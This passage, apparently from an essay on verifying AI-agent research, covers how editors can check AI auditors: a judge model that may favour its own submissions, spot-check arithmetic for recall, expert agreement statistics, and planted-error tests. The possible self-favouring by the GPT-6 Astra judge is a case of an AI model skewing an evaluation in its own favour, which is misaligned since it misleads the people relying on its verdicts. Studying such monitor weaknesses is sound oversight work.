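Each of these studies relied on a language model for some of the checking. An editor who can't judge an agent's paper might rely on an AI auditor that has read the full log, but she can't inspect the auditor's reasoning either. GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions in *Into the Unknown* and was also one of the contestants. It passed 11 of its own 15 submissions on honesty and accuracy, and six from the next best agent. The lead may be genuine, since models don't always favor their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, found the highest rate of unused evidence in its own traces. A second judge from another company would help settle the question, though both models could miss the same errors.

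When an auditor reports an error and says where to find it, the editor can check the claim without having to trust the auditor. If it reports that the paper gives a sample of 400 but the data file has 40 rows, she can open the file. One participant in Queen and colleagues' study checked a claim this way when the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency. The participant pointed to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. When an auditor reports no errors, the editor has no specific claim to check. The paper may be sound, or the auditor may have missed something.

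People therefore have to spot-check the claims an auditor passes as well as those it flags. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 claims and flags 60. People check all 60 and confirm 50 errors, so its precision is 83%. They also check a random 100 of the 940 claims it passed and find no errors. By the same arithmetic as for excluded studies, up to 26 errors could remain among the 940, at 95% confidence. The auditor may therefore have caught as few as 66% of the errors (50 of 76).

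This works only if the people checking can recognise an error. A checker who looks only at the passages the auditor cites will probably repeat the auditor's mistakes, so she should search the record herself. Even then, she may miss a subtle fault. In Queen and colleagues' study, four researchers who had the paper and the code found one planted error between them.

The spot check by Ríos-García and colleagues illustrates another limit, because the experts who reviewed the model's labels hardly agreed on which ones were wrong. The three experts looked at 25 traces and accepted 95.7% of the labels. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but two people who each rejected 4% of the labels at random would still agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.067, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that kappa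 tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, and prefer an adjusted version, which gave 0.853. The check still supports the claim that most labels were acceptable.

The agreement figures also appear to cover only labels and links that the model had produced. Evidence counted as unused when a link was missing, and approving the model's links does not show whether it missed any. To test the 68% figure, the experts would have had to read traces from scratch and draw the links themselves.

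People and AI auditors may also disagree because they have different information. Wang and colleagues had people review 20 of the AI auditor's labels, and the reviewers changed six, all to "supported". They changed five of these because they found run records missing from the auditor's files. Wang and colleagues selected the 20 cases, so the result isn't an error rate for the whole audit.

Planted errors give a more direct measure of what an auditor misses, because whoever plants them knows how many there are. A journal could test its auditor this way, just as it might test a reviewing tool with altered manuscripts, but it would learn little about kinds of error it hadn't thought to plant.

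An auditor, human or machine, cannot tell from the record of one run whether the answer depended on the data. If the log contains only an instrument's readings, the auditor also cannot discover that the instrument was badly calibrated, and someone has to measure again in the laboratory to find out.
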